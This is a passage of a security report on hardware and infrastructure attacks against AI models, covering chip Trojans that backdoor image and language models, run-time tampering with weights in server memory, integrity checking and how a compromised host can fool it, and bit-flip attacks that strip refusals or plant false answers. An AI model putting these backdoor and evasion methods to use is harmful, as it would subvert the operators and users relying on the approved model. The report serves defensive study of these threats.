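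The HAMLOCK attack splits a backdoor between the model, which detects the trigger, and the chip, which produces the wrong answer. In an ordinary backdoor, the model does both. The supplier edits one to three neurons (units that each compute one number) so that they give an unusually high value when a small square of pixels appears in the image. This signal doesn't affect the rest of the model, which still classifies the image correctly. A Trojan on the altered chip monitors those neurons. In the simplest version, it reads a single bit, the sign of one number. When the signal appears, the Trojan adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class, so that class gets the highest score.

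The researchers tested this on four image collections, from handwritten digits to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. With the Trojan active, the one-neuron version succeeded every time and the three-neuron version 93% to 100% of the time. Without it, the same edited models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

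The researchers also tested HAMLOCK against nine published backdoor defences. Two scanners that examine a whole model flagged none of the edited models. Four methods that look for triggered inputs did about as well as guessing. Retraining and pruning the model left the attack working on at least 89% of triggered images. The researchers then ran the same six detectors on an older backdoor that sits entirely in the weights. Only two, both with access to the model's internals, caught it reliably, flagging 81% to 100% of triggered inputs. The other four also did poorly on the older backdoor, so their failure against HAMLOCK is little evidence that it is especially hard to detect. The researchers ran no hardware tests, which they judged impractical for such a small circuit.

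### Extending the attack to language models

A Trojan that boosts one class can't produce a coherent sentence, so *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* redesigns both halves of the attack for language models. The paper was published in November 2026 by a team that includes several of the HAMLOCK researchers. The attacker is again a supplier that fits a customer's model to a custom accelerator.

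The chip detects the trigger by comparing up to eight pairs of numbers inside the model, and it activates only if every pair is in the required order. It then overwrites a few other internal values with numbers that ordinary text almost never produces. The supplier has edited the weights so that this pattern starts the attacker's chosen response. The model generates the rest of the response itself, so the reply can fit the prompt.

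The main tests used three models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Attacks meant to make the model refuse harmless requests succeeded on 99.9% of triggered prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 99.7% for Llama-2-7B. With the Trojan inactive, the rates were 3.3% and 9.4%, compared with 3.9% and 3.4% for the original models. Attacks meant to make the model comply with harmful requests succeeded about 82% of the time on both. On Llama-2-70B, success rates ranged from 78% to 96% depending on the goal.

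One version needs no trigger in the prompt. An accelerator processes the user's text and the model's own output in separate phases, and the Trojan can detect which phase is under way, so it can activate when the model itself writes a particular word. For example, if a user asked for a recommended AI assistant, the attack would begin when the model wrote "OpenAI". Screening prompts for suspicious words would not help. This version succeeded at least 99.7% of the time in the refusal tests.

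The defences did better here than against HAMLOCK. BEAT, which queries a model from outside to detect backdoors that make it comply with harmful requests, caught 93% to 97% of triggered prompts when the malicious text began immediately, but only 5% to 12% when the Trojan delayed that text by 32 tokens (short pieces of text). Another detector, ConfGuard, flagged only 11% of triggered prompts in one of the refusal tests, but its scores separated them from clean prompts fairly well (0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A defender who tuned its threshold might catch many more.

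### Why separate inspections miss the combination

Because these split attacks need both the edited model and the altered chip, the model gives normal answers on a clean machine even when a test includes the trigger. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much either, because backdoor scanners look for a link between a trigger and a response, and here that link passes through the chip. In the language model attack, the weights associate the malicious response with a pattern of internal values that only the Trojan supplies.

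An inspector who has only the chip would have trouble recognizing the Trojan, because it consists of a few comparisons and a way to overwrite some numbers, and accelerators are full of such circuits. Some detection tools search for wires that almost never change state, since a rare trigger usually needs one. But each comparison in the language model attack is true for about half of all inputs, and only the combination is rare. Running a different model on the chip would not produce the attacker's response, which is in the edited weights.

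Testing the model and chip together, or re-running the same work on other hardware, exposes the attack only if a test activates the trigger.

The threat model fits a company that sends its model to a small chip designer, because one supplier then has access to both the model and the chip. It fits less well when a developer buys standard GPUs and loads its own weights, because the attacker would need one accomplice at the chip maker and another who could edit the model. GPUs also run many different models, so none of their circuits is permanently assigned to a particular neuron. *HAMLOCK* suggests that an attacker who also controlled the vendor's software could direct the chosen neurons to altered parts of a general-purpose accelerator, but it does not test this on a GPU.

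### Wearing out the arithmetic

An attacker can also corrupt a chip's results without adding any circuitry. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that relies on A + B being equal to B + A. Swapping an adder's input wires leaves its answer unchanged but shifts electrical stress from some transistors to others, which then age faster and switch more slowly. Eventually some calculations don't finish within a clock cycle, and the chip uses a wrong result.

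The attacker in this case is a foundry or a vendor of licensed circuit blocks. The altered adders still give correct answers when the designer tests the finished chips before selling them. Chip makers leave a timing margin for normal ageing, so accuracy holds steady until the extra delay exceeds that margin, then declines. After four simulated years, the average loss of accuracy was 51% for image models, 26% for a model that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for a language model. The largest loss was 64%.

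Heidary and Joardar simulated all of this, using models of a 22-nanometre process. They included the timing margin but did not test any method of detecting the rewired adders. The attack is less useful for subversion than a Trojan because it has no trigger, so the attacker cannot choose which answers go wrong. Routine monitoring should also catch the general loss of accuracy it causes. Running the chip at a lower clock speed would probably restore correct results for a while.

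The studies differ a good deal in how much their researchers built.

| Study | What the researchers ran | Cost in circuitry and power |
|---|---|---|
| *FINN-Tro* | Whole attack on a real FPGA board | Up to 7.5% more of one circuit element; power within 9 milliwatts of the original |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Whole attack on a real FPGA board | 0.24% more circuitry; no added running time |
| *HAMLOCK* | Attacks on image models; Trojan circuit laid out in software for a 45-nanometre process, with no chip made | At most 0.1% more area; up to 3.4% more power |
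| *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* | Attacks on language models; Trojan circuit only in simulation, inside a design for a toy model | 10 extra circuit elements among about 375,000; 0.07% more power |
| Heidary and Joardar | Simulation only | No added circuitry |

The language model results need the most caution. The toy model in the circuit design has about 260,000 weights, thousands of times fewer than any model in the attack tests, so the success rates seem to come from software that imitates the Trojan's effect. The researchers acknowledge that their circuit simulation confirms how the hardware functions but does not test whether the attack succeeds, and nobody in these five studies manufactured an altered chip.

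### What chip inspection can find

A buyer who suspects a Trojan can measure a chip from outside or take it apart. Measurement compares the chip's power use and timing with those of a chip known to be clean. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this comparison typically works only if the Trojan makes up at least about one part in 1,000 to 10,000 of the whole design.

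By this rough rule, measurement might detect HAMLOCK's smallest circuit in the smallest accelerator in the study, where it takes up about one part in 1,300, but not in the largest, where it takes up about one part in 40,000. A Trojan would be far harder to detect in a data-centre chip such as NVIDIA's B200, which has 208 billion transistors, although an attacker might need to repeat it in many of the chip's identical computing units. Measurement also requires a clean chip for comparison, and none exists if the Trojan was in the original design.

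Taking a chip apart gives more direct evidence. Technicians grind or etch away its layers, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the intended layout. Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four chips with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team could not alter the finished chips, so it made small changes to the design files instead. A second team, which did not know what the changes were, searched for them by comparing the files with images of the chips. All About Circuits reports that the second team found 37 of the 40 changes.

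All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, and the researchers thought machine learning could probably fix this, according to Ruhr University Bochum's account of the study. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better comparison method and missed none of the changes. But they also found a more basic problem. Designers build chips from standard cells that each perform a simple logical operation, and some pairs of cells with opposite outputs look the same in the images. They used such pairs to design a backdoor in a small open-source processor that gives an attacker higher privileges and that this kind of inspection could not detect.

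The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and current AI accelerators have much smaller features. More sensitive imaging could distinguish some of the pairs, but at a high cost. A cheaper solution is for designers to identify the look-alike cells in advance and avoid them, with little loss of space or speed.

Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. This matters less for changes made in the masks, because every chip made from those masks has the same flaw. Sampling is much less likely to catch a few chips substituted during packaging or shipping. Imaging doesn't help if the Trojan was already in the layout that inspectors use as their reference, as it would be if it came from a corrupted design tool or a licensed block.

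### The missing field evidence

Nobody has publicly documented a hardware Trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges the lack of widespread incidents and cites older cases in other chips, including a backdoor that researchers Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported in 2012 in an FPGA sold for military use. The feature existed, but other experts thought it was probably a leftover debugging function, and nobody has shown that anyone added it to attack customers.

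The best-known allegation of hardware tampering in servers is unproven, and no one has publicly shown an altered board. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese operatives had placed tiny spy chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it examined. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

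The reported attack was technically plausible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a small device on the line between a Supermicro BMC and its flash chip could change the firmware as the controller read it. The following year another researcher, Monta Elkins, added a two-dollar chip to a Cisco firewall and used it to gain administrator access. These demonstrations don't show that the reported attack happened, and both used parts added to a circuit board, which are easier to add and to find than changes inside a chip.

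The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because few buyers take chips apart, and research on inspection suggests that those who do could miss a careful change. However, a Trojan in a widely sold chip would be present in many copies for years, and it could be discovered in any one of them. Suspicion can have consequences even without physical evidence, as when Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chip.

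### Why firmware is usually the easier route

An attacker who wants to change a model's answers would usually do better to tamper with firmware than with a chip. Changes to a chip have to be made before manufacture, often years before the target model exists, and the attacker can't correct mistakes later. With firmware, the attacker can wait until they know what a particular server runs, alter its firmware remotely, and restore the original afterwards. An altered chip remains as evidence and may point to a particular design house or factory.

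Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the design files could alter a chip by swapping standard cells, and that normal production would carry the change through to the finished chips. The harder part is knowing which cells to swap to get a useful result in a design with billions of transistors.

With the programmable Trojan, the attacker needs to know less about the model in advance but needs access to the machine later. In a data centre, an attacker with that access could often tamper with the driver or firmware that loads the weights and not need the Trojan. Software that can write to the accelerator's memory can also do most of what the Trojans in these studies do, such as replacing a few weights or overwriting a few internal values.

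Altering the chip gives an attacker an advantage against a target that has secured every layer above the hardware. A Trojan in the accelerator survives a complete rewrite of the server's firmware, and it can act on weights after the stored file has passed every check. This would matter most to a state that can influence a chip's design or production and is willing to wait for the chip to reach a valuable customer.

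## How a compromised machine changes a model after it has been checked

An attacker who controls part of a server can let the genuine model file pass its checks, then change the copy in memory that the server uses to produce answers. The attacker therefore doesn't have to forge a signature or hide a change from the tools that inspect model files.

### From signed file to answer

A program on the server first reads the model file from the drive, hashes it and compares the result with the publisher's signed manifest. If the developer distributes encrypted weights, the server then obtains a key and decrypts them, because the accelerators compute on decrypted weights. Encryption is mainly a defence against theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide what they call confidential inference into protecting the model and protecting the user's data.

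The weights usually go into the main processor's memory next. The GPU driver copies them from there to the accelerators' memory, often after other software has converted them to a more compact number format or divided them among several chips. The accelerators use this copy for every token they produce.

The signature check shows only that the file contained the approved weights when the program read it. But users need the weights in the accelerators' memory to match the approved weights whenever the model is answering, and a server may run for weeks without reloading the file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

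A drive with malicious firmware could swap a model's weights after they are checked but before they are loaded. A program that hashes a file and then loads it may read it from the drive twice, especially if the file is too big to keep in memory in between. The drive could return the genuine file the first time and an altered one the second. Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) found a flaw with a similar effect in the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the part of Linux that hashes files as the system opens them. Their attack made Linux run a malicious file even though IMA had computed the correct hash. Intel has since proposed IMA to fill a "notable gap" in run-time checking on protected virtual machines, so the flaw also matters for servers that run AI models.

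A loader can avoid the double read by hashing the same bytes in memory that it is about to use, but this may slow loading. Spoczynski and Melara point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) that many systems now move data into GPU memory without involving the main processor, whereas signature checks run on the main processor. An operator who wants the check therefore has to give up the direct transfer. The bytes also remain writable after the check.

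Eclypsium's October 2026 report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, lists adapters, system prompts and runtime state as targets, along with weights, according to International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026). The report warns that a component with enough privileges can alter any of these after the normal checks have finished, leaving an "integrity gap" between what the operator loaded and what is producing the answers.

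An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task or customer. One server may hold many adapters, so an attacker can target a single customer by altering one. A system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model, stored as ordinary text. An attacker can rewrite it without knowing how the weights work, though the model's output might reveal the new instructions if someone asks for them. Runtime state includes the intermediate results that the accelerators keep for each conversation. Changing these results could alter one user's answers and leave no trace once the conversation ends.

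### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

Eclypsium researched its report with NVIDIA and published it on 29 October 2026. CNN had exclusive early access, and Lyngaas (2026) covered the report there the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*. The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform but said other makers' hardware could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

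The attacker needs considerable access. According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of the CNN story, the attacker must first reach either the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU), and certain security settings must be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system that handles networking and storage work for the main processor. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

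Like other network cards, the DPU can access memory directly. The operating system doesn't carry out each write, so security software that monitors programs and their requests to the operating system has no event to record.

In one demonstration, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would be unaware of it. That presumably excludes breaking into the DPU or BMC and working out which weights to change.

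Users would have trouble noticing the tampering because both answers resemble ordinary mistakes. Kalaycı mentions an erroneous AI-assisted US intelligence report from spring 2026 that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship, though no one has suggested that tampering caused the error. An analyst who received an inflated forecast about Taiwan would probably assume the model had made a mistake before suspecting the server.

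According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the server's defences would also have trouble detecting the compromise, which it describes as "outside the visibility of traditional security controls". This is plausible for security software that runs in the operating system, but a tool that inspected the DPU's own firmware might detect the intrusion that made the attack possible.

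Eclypsium sells a tool of that kind, which checks AI servers, accelerators and management controllers for vulnerabilities and tampering, so the company benefits if customers take the threat seriously. It also has a business tie to NVIDIA, whose start-up programme it joined in December 2025. But NVIDIA had little to gain from exaggerating an attack on its own platform, and two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN judged them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the National Security Agency and CISA.

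何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. NVIDIA also announced a new security platform intended to protect against hardware attacks and keep AI agents under control.

### How much access the attack needs

NVIDIA's reply is consistent with Eclypsium's report, since the attack works only when certain protections are off. NVIDIA stresses that the protections work, and Eclypsium that their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

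It therefore matters how often operators leave these protections off, but there seems to be no public count. NVIDIA's documentation gives one reason to think some do, which is that the fastest configuration can conflict with the safest one. Operators who let network cards write directly to GPU memory have to give up the IOMMU's protection. This doesn't necessarily leave their servers open to Eclypsium's attack, which may depend on other settings.

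As a longer-term solution, NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends hardware-enforced isolation that removes implicit trust in the host machine. A server that used this fully would be much harder to attack than the one in the demonstration.

The demonstration is good evidence for the final step of an attack, because it shows that someone with write access to memory can change a model's answers on a real AI platform while the stored file stays genuine. It is weaker evidence about how precisely an attacker can control those changes. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 gives the size of the rise in the forecast or reports whether the altered models did worse on unrelated questions, which routine testing might detect.

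An attacker may not need firmware to change the weights. Geller identifies the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. In a laboratory test reported in *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. Most AI programs are written in Python and typically load dozens of outside modules. Stojaczyk and Tinoco found that security tools focused on the main processor miss this attack too.

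Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring. Its sensor links every GPU task to the Python code that started it, so a module that rewrites weights leaves a record. A DPU writing to memory starts no GPU task, so this kind of sensor would probably miss the write. The company is also working on detecting the weight changes themselves.

Administrator access to the host is enough to change the weights, but an implant in a DPU or BMC is harder to notice and can repeat the change after a clean reinstallation.

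### The four guarantees under run-time tampering

Of the four assurances described at the start, the one about the model's files remains closest to true. The file on the drive is still the approved one, and hashing it again will give the expected result, but the file no longer determines what users receive.

The earlier test results no longer give assurance that the model behaves as it did in testing, because the server is no longer using the weights that were tested. Testing again on the altered server would help only if the questions touched the altered subject. A model that gives bad advice about chest pain might still answer a thousand questions about mathematics and programming correctly. An attacker who could make the change in under a minute might also be able to reverse it when testing began.

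Some alterations would be hard to catch even by testing the model with questions on the right subject. Geller quotes an example from the Eclypsium report in which a subtle change biases a coding model towards "weakening certificate validation". Certificate validation is how a program confirms that it has connected to the right server. The model's code would still run and pass most tests, and a reviewer who found the weakness would probably take it for a common programming error.

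A compromised machine also can't guarantee that an answer came from the approved model. The answer will still carry the model's name, and any signature will still be valid, because neither depends on the weights. An attacker with access to memory could also edit the answer before the server signs it, without changing the weights.

Even an accurate log can fail to reveal that the model was changed. If the server records each prompt and answer correctly, the log will show the bad answer next to the name and hash of a model that didn't produce it. It won't show the write to memory. A careful attacker could also falsify the entries, but may see no need, since an accurate record of a plausible mistake looks harmless. The log still preserves the prompts, so an investigator could later run them on a clean copy of the model.

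### The same change during training

A change to a running model's weights in memory normally disappears when the server reloads the weights from the file. During training, the same change can become permanent, because training software regularly saves the current weights, including the change, to disk as a checkpoint. Further training may weaken or erase it. If it survives, the developer will sign the altered weights and distribute them as the approved model.

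| | Change to a running model | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is stored | Memory of one server | Saved weights |
| Who gets altered answers | Users of that server | Users of every copy |
| What removes it | Reloading, unless an implant repeats the change | Retraining, or returning to an earlier checkpoint |
| Result of a signature check | Passes, because the file is genuine | Passes, because the developer signed the altered file |
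| Evidence afterwards | Little or none in the model | The file itself |

The permanent file helps defenders because they can keep it for months, test it on clean machines and run new detection methods on it as they appear. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* describes a two-stage method for finding backdoors in adapters (LoRA is the most common type) before deployment. This kind of scanning can't find a change made at run time.

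Training clusters are the more valuable target, since one successful change reaches everyone who uses the model. They are also fewer and easier to guard than the servers that run finished models, which may belong to several cloud companies in different countries. An attacker interested in one customer, such as a government ministry with its own servers, would have good reason to alter the model running on those servers instead, because the change would affect only that customer and other users could not discover it by accident.

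Between training and deployment, engineers may fine-tune a model, remove less useful weights or convert the rest to a more compact format. Spoczynski and Melara note that each of these steps produces a new version that someone has to measure and sign again. A compromised machine used for one of these steps could permanently change the model without touching the training cluster, and the new signature would cover the change.

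### Checking the weights again in memory

To detect run-time tampering, the operator could hash the weights in the accelerators' memory at intervals and compare the result with a reference hash from a clean load. This reference usually differs from the publisher's hash of the file, because software may have converted and divided the weights while loading them.

Speed has been a major obstacle to rechecking a model's weights. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the main processor can take several minutes. The server would also have to copy the weights back from the accelerators first. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU, where the weights already are, and report that this takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. At that rate, checking 100 gigabytes would take less than a tenth of a second, so a server could do it every minute and spend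 less than 0.2% of its time on these checks.

This figure is close to the limits of the hardware. Spoczynski and Melara give GPU memory speeds of one terabyte per second or more, and at one terabyte per second, just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond. Their rate therefore requires faster memory, which current data-centre accelerators have, and hashing that can keep up with it. Even at a tenth of that rate, the check would be much faster than one that takes several minutes. When a model is spread over many accelerators, they can all check their own shares at the same time.

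The design arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The software divides the weights into blocks, hashes each one, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole model. If an engineer updates one block, the software needs to recompute only the hashes between that block and the top, which takes about 17 steps for 100,000 blocks. The tree also shows which part of a model has changed. It saves much less work when a defender is looking for tampering, because the defender doesn't know which block an attacker might have altered and has to hash them all.

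The interval between checks determines what an honest checker can catch. Suppose that it runs every T seconds and an alteration lasts d seconds. If d is at least T, a check will fall within the alteration. If d is shorter and the attacker doesn't know the schedule, the chance of catching it is about

d / T.

An hourly check has a 1 in 60 chance of catching an alteration that lasts one minute. An attacker who made 40 such alterations would have a roughly even chance of being caught. Checking every minute would catch nearly all of them. Irregular timing also helps, because an attacker who can predict the checks can restore the original weights just before each one.

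Repeated hashing can detect changes to the weights because the weights are supposed to stay the same. The intermediate results of a conversation change with every token, so there is no fixed value to compare them against. An operator can also hash the system prompt, which does have a fixed value. But these hashes won't detect an attacker who edits answers as they leave the server, because that changes neither the weights nor the prompt.

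### When the checker runs on the compromised machine

All of this assumes that the check itself can be trusted. In an ordinary server, software on the host starts the hashing program on the GPU and receives the result. An attacker who controls the host can replace the program or the result. They can also leave both alone and give the program the original values of the weights they have changed. They need to store only those values, not a second copy of the model. The iLOBleed implant used a simpler version of this deception when it falsely reported that updates had succeeded.

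Spoczynski and Melara acknowledge the problem. They list faster checking as available now, but say tamper-proof checking and hardware attestation will require Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a protected virtual machine to include its accelerators. Until servers have TDX Connect or something similar, their method mostly makes an existing check faster.

General-purpose monitoring has the same weakness. Many Linux monitoring tools rely on eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns that a compromised eBPF program can feed these tools false data. The kernel verifies each program only once, when it loads, so these programs also have a gap between checking and use. The association recommends a framework from MITRE, a US research organisation, that continuously checks the hardware, the loaded software and the running state as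 separate layers.

A checker on the same server can still be useful if the attacker controls only some of the server's components. For example, a network card with malicious firmware might be able to alter weights in GPU memory but not to write to the host's memory. A hashing program that the host started would read the altered weights and report the mismatch. The DPU in Eclypsium's attack is harder to defend against because it can change both code and data in the machine's memory, which may include the checker's code. The attacker would have to find and disable the checker without crashing the server, which takes more work than changing the weights alone.

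## How small a change to the weights is enough

An attacker who can write to a server's memory may need to alter only a few of a model's billions of weights. Most of the evidence comes from research on bit flips, in which a stored binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers cause these flips with ordinary software that runs on the same machine as the model and disturbs its memory. A firmware implant with direct access to memory could make the same changes more easily, so this research is relevant to supply-chain compromise even though the attacks it studies don't rely on it.

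### How a computer stores a weight

Language models often use 16 bits for each weight. In the half-precision format (FP16), as Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) explain in *PrisonBreak*, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction. If s is the sign bit, and E and F are the exponent and fraction bits read as binary numbers, then

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

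For a weight of 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110 (14 in decimal) and the fraction bits are all zero, so the formula gives 2^(−1) × 1 = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110 (30 in decimal), and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit instead changes the weight by about 0.0005.

| Bit flipped | Exponent bits | New value of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
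| Sign | 01110 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 11110 | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 00110 | about 0.002 |
| Last exponent bit | 01111 | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 01110 | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 01110 | about 0.5005 |

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If one weight is 32,768 and the others are below 1, that weight's input dominates the sum, and the oversized result passes to later layers. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 would greatly enlarge nearly every weight in a trained model, because that bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2.

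The damage from a flip depends on the format. BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, and no flip can take it outside that range. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that attacks on INT8 models typically need more flips for this reason, although their own attack needed about the same number in both formats.

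### Ruining a model with one flip

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge and arrange the bits in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row rapidly enough, the rows beside it leak faster, and some bits may flip before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that belongs to another program without permission to write to it.

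*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do this on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested, and two of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. They made 50 attempts on each of five image models, moving a different weight onto the vulnerable memory cell each time, and reported the worst result.

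One bit flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80% to below 0.1%. The other four models fell from between 57% and 77% to about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. On average, the attacker needed only eight of the 50 attempts to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Flips in fraction bits made almost no difference.

Language models can fail in the same way. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, an earlier attack called SBFA flipped one bit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights, and reduced its scores in reading comprehension, arithmetic and trivia to zero.

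SBFA searches for the most damaging bit, whereas a random flip usually does little damage. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested random flips on a version of Microsoft's Phi model. The model's average score across 13 benchmarks was 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two flips in the same weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a harsher test that flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits of a small language model's main weights. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined it, and the researchers traced some of those failures to a single bit.

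Like other crude sabotage, a failure this bad would soon be obvious to the operator, who could reload the weights.

### Changing one behaviour and leaving the rest

To stay hidden, a change must alter a weight less than flipping its top exponent bit would. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, which plants a backdoor in an image model by flipping one bit. Across four image collections, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for an average of 99.6% of images containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%.

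Li and colleagues explain that flipping a weight's top exponent bit breaks the model completely, while flipping a fraction bit changes too little. OneFlip therefore looks for a positive weight that flipping a lower exponent bit would raise to between 1 and 2. For example, a weight of 0.08 would become 1.28. The new value is large for a weight but not extreme, and the change has little effect on how the model classifies most images. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight, and adds it to any image they want the model to misclassify.

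OneFlip works on models that use 32 bits per weight. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack, SOLEFLIP, on models that use fewer bits per weight.

Controlling what a language model says takes a few more bit flips. Coalson and colleagues removed the refusals of ten open models with 5 to 25 flips and little loss of ordinary ability. The attack by Guo and colleagues is closer to the concern here because it makes a model give chosen false answers to chosen questions. They attacked three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, and 3 to 14 flips were enough to make each one give false answers about both the first US president and the world's highest mountain.

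The attack needed four bit flips in the INT8 version of Qwen3-8B. Afterwards the model still scored 76% in reading comprehension and 81% in arithmetic, but only 48% in trivia. An attack with a different aim left the same model at 68% in trivia, so the unmodified model probably scored at least that high. This 20-point gap was similar in the other two models, at 19 and 25 points. An operator who tested general knowledge would probably notice a loss of this size, which makes this attack much easier to detect than OneFlip.

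Planting a plausible falsehood took fewer bit flips than planting an absurd one. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Making it answer two questions with the unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and lowered its other scores more. Plausible falsehoods likely take fewer flips because a model already gives some probability to a related wrong answer, so the attacker has less to change. They are also harder for defenders to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.

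Flipping a bit outside the weights can also change a model's output. Many services process a shared system prompt once and keep the intermediate results in GPU memory for every later request. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) simulated bit flips in this cache in software. In one test, the model was supposed to refuse to make medical claims. In 11 of 30 trials, flipping the top fraction bit of one cached value led the model to refuse and then make a medical claim anyway. Reloading the weights would not remove such an error, because the error is in the cache.

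### What error-correcting memory can stop

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data so that the hardware can detect flipped bits and repair some of them. On the NVIDIA workstation cards in these studies, each 16-byte block has one byte of check bits. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit that was correct, in which case the hardware flips that bit too and raises no alarm.

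All eight bit flips in *GPUHammer* were single-bit errors, which error correction would have repaired. But error correction was off, as it often is on these GPUs, because it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine learning by 3% to 10%.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) also assumes that error correction is off, and reports that two cloud providers rented out such cards with it off by default. The researchers flipped bits in the GPU's page tables rather than in a model. Page tables determine what memory each program can reach, so the flips let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. From there the researchers took control of the host machine, even with the IOMMU on.

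They also used this access to ruin models without changing their weights. They altered one instruction in the copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, that was loaded on the GPU. The accuracy of all five image models fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Hashing the weights in memory would catch even a single flipped bit but would not detect this attack, so a defender would also have to check the code on the GPU.

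*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that error correction can fail on these cards. Its attack read the rows next to the target far more intensively than earlier attacks had, and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | What the researchers achieved | Error correction |
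|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image models | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of GPU memory and the host | Off |
| GPUThor | about 114,000 | Control of the host | Off and on |

With error correction on, the researchers found 94 errors on the A6000 that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that it missed. Each detected error crashes the GPU, so an attacker could crash it about once an hour. But programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detects an error, and they can use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues took control of the host through both kinds of error, although the detected kind required the IOMMU to be off. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

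These results do not apply directly to the largest AI servers. The researchers got no flips on any of the newer cards they tested, or on an NVIDIA A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory. The earlier GPUHammer tests also produced no flips on an A100 with this type of memory, which data-centre accelerators such as the H100 use too. However, laboratory tests on high-bandwidth memory chips outside a GPU have produced flips, so such memory is not immune. Newer versions also correct some errors inside the memory chip, which could both repair single flips and hide them from researchers.

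### Why an implant would have an easier task

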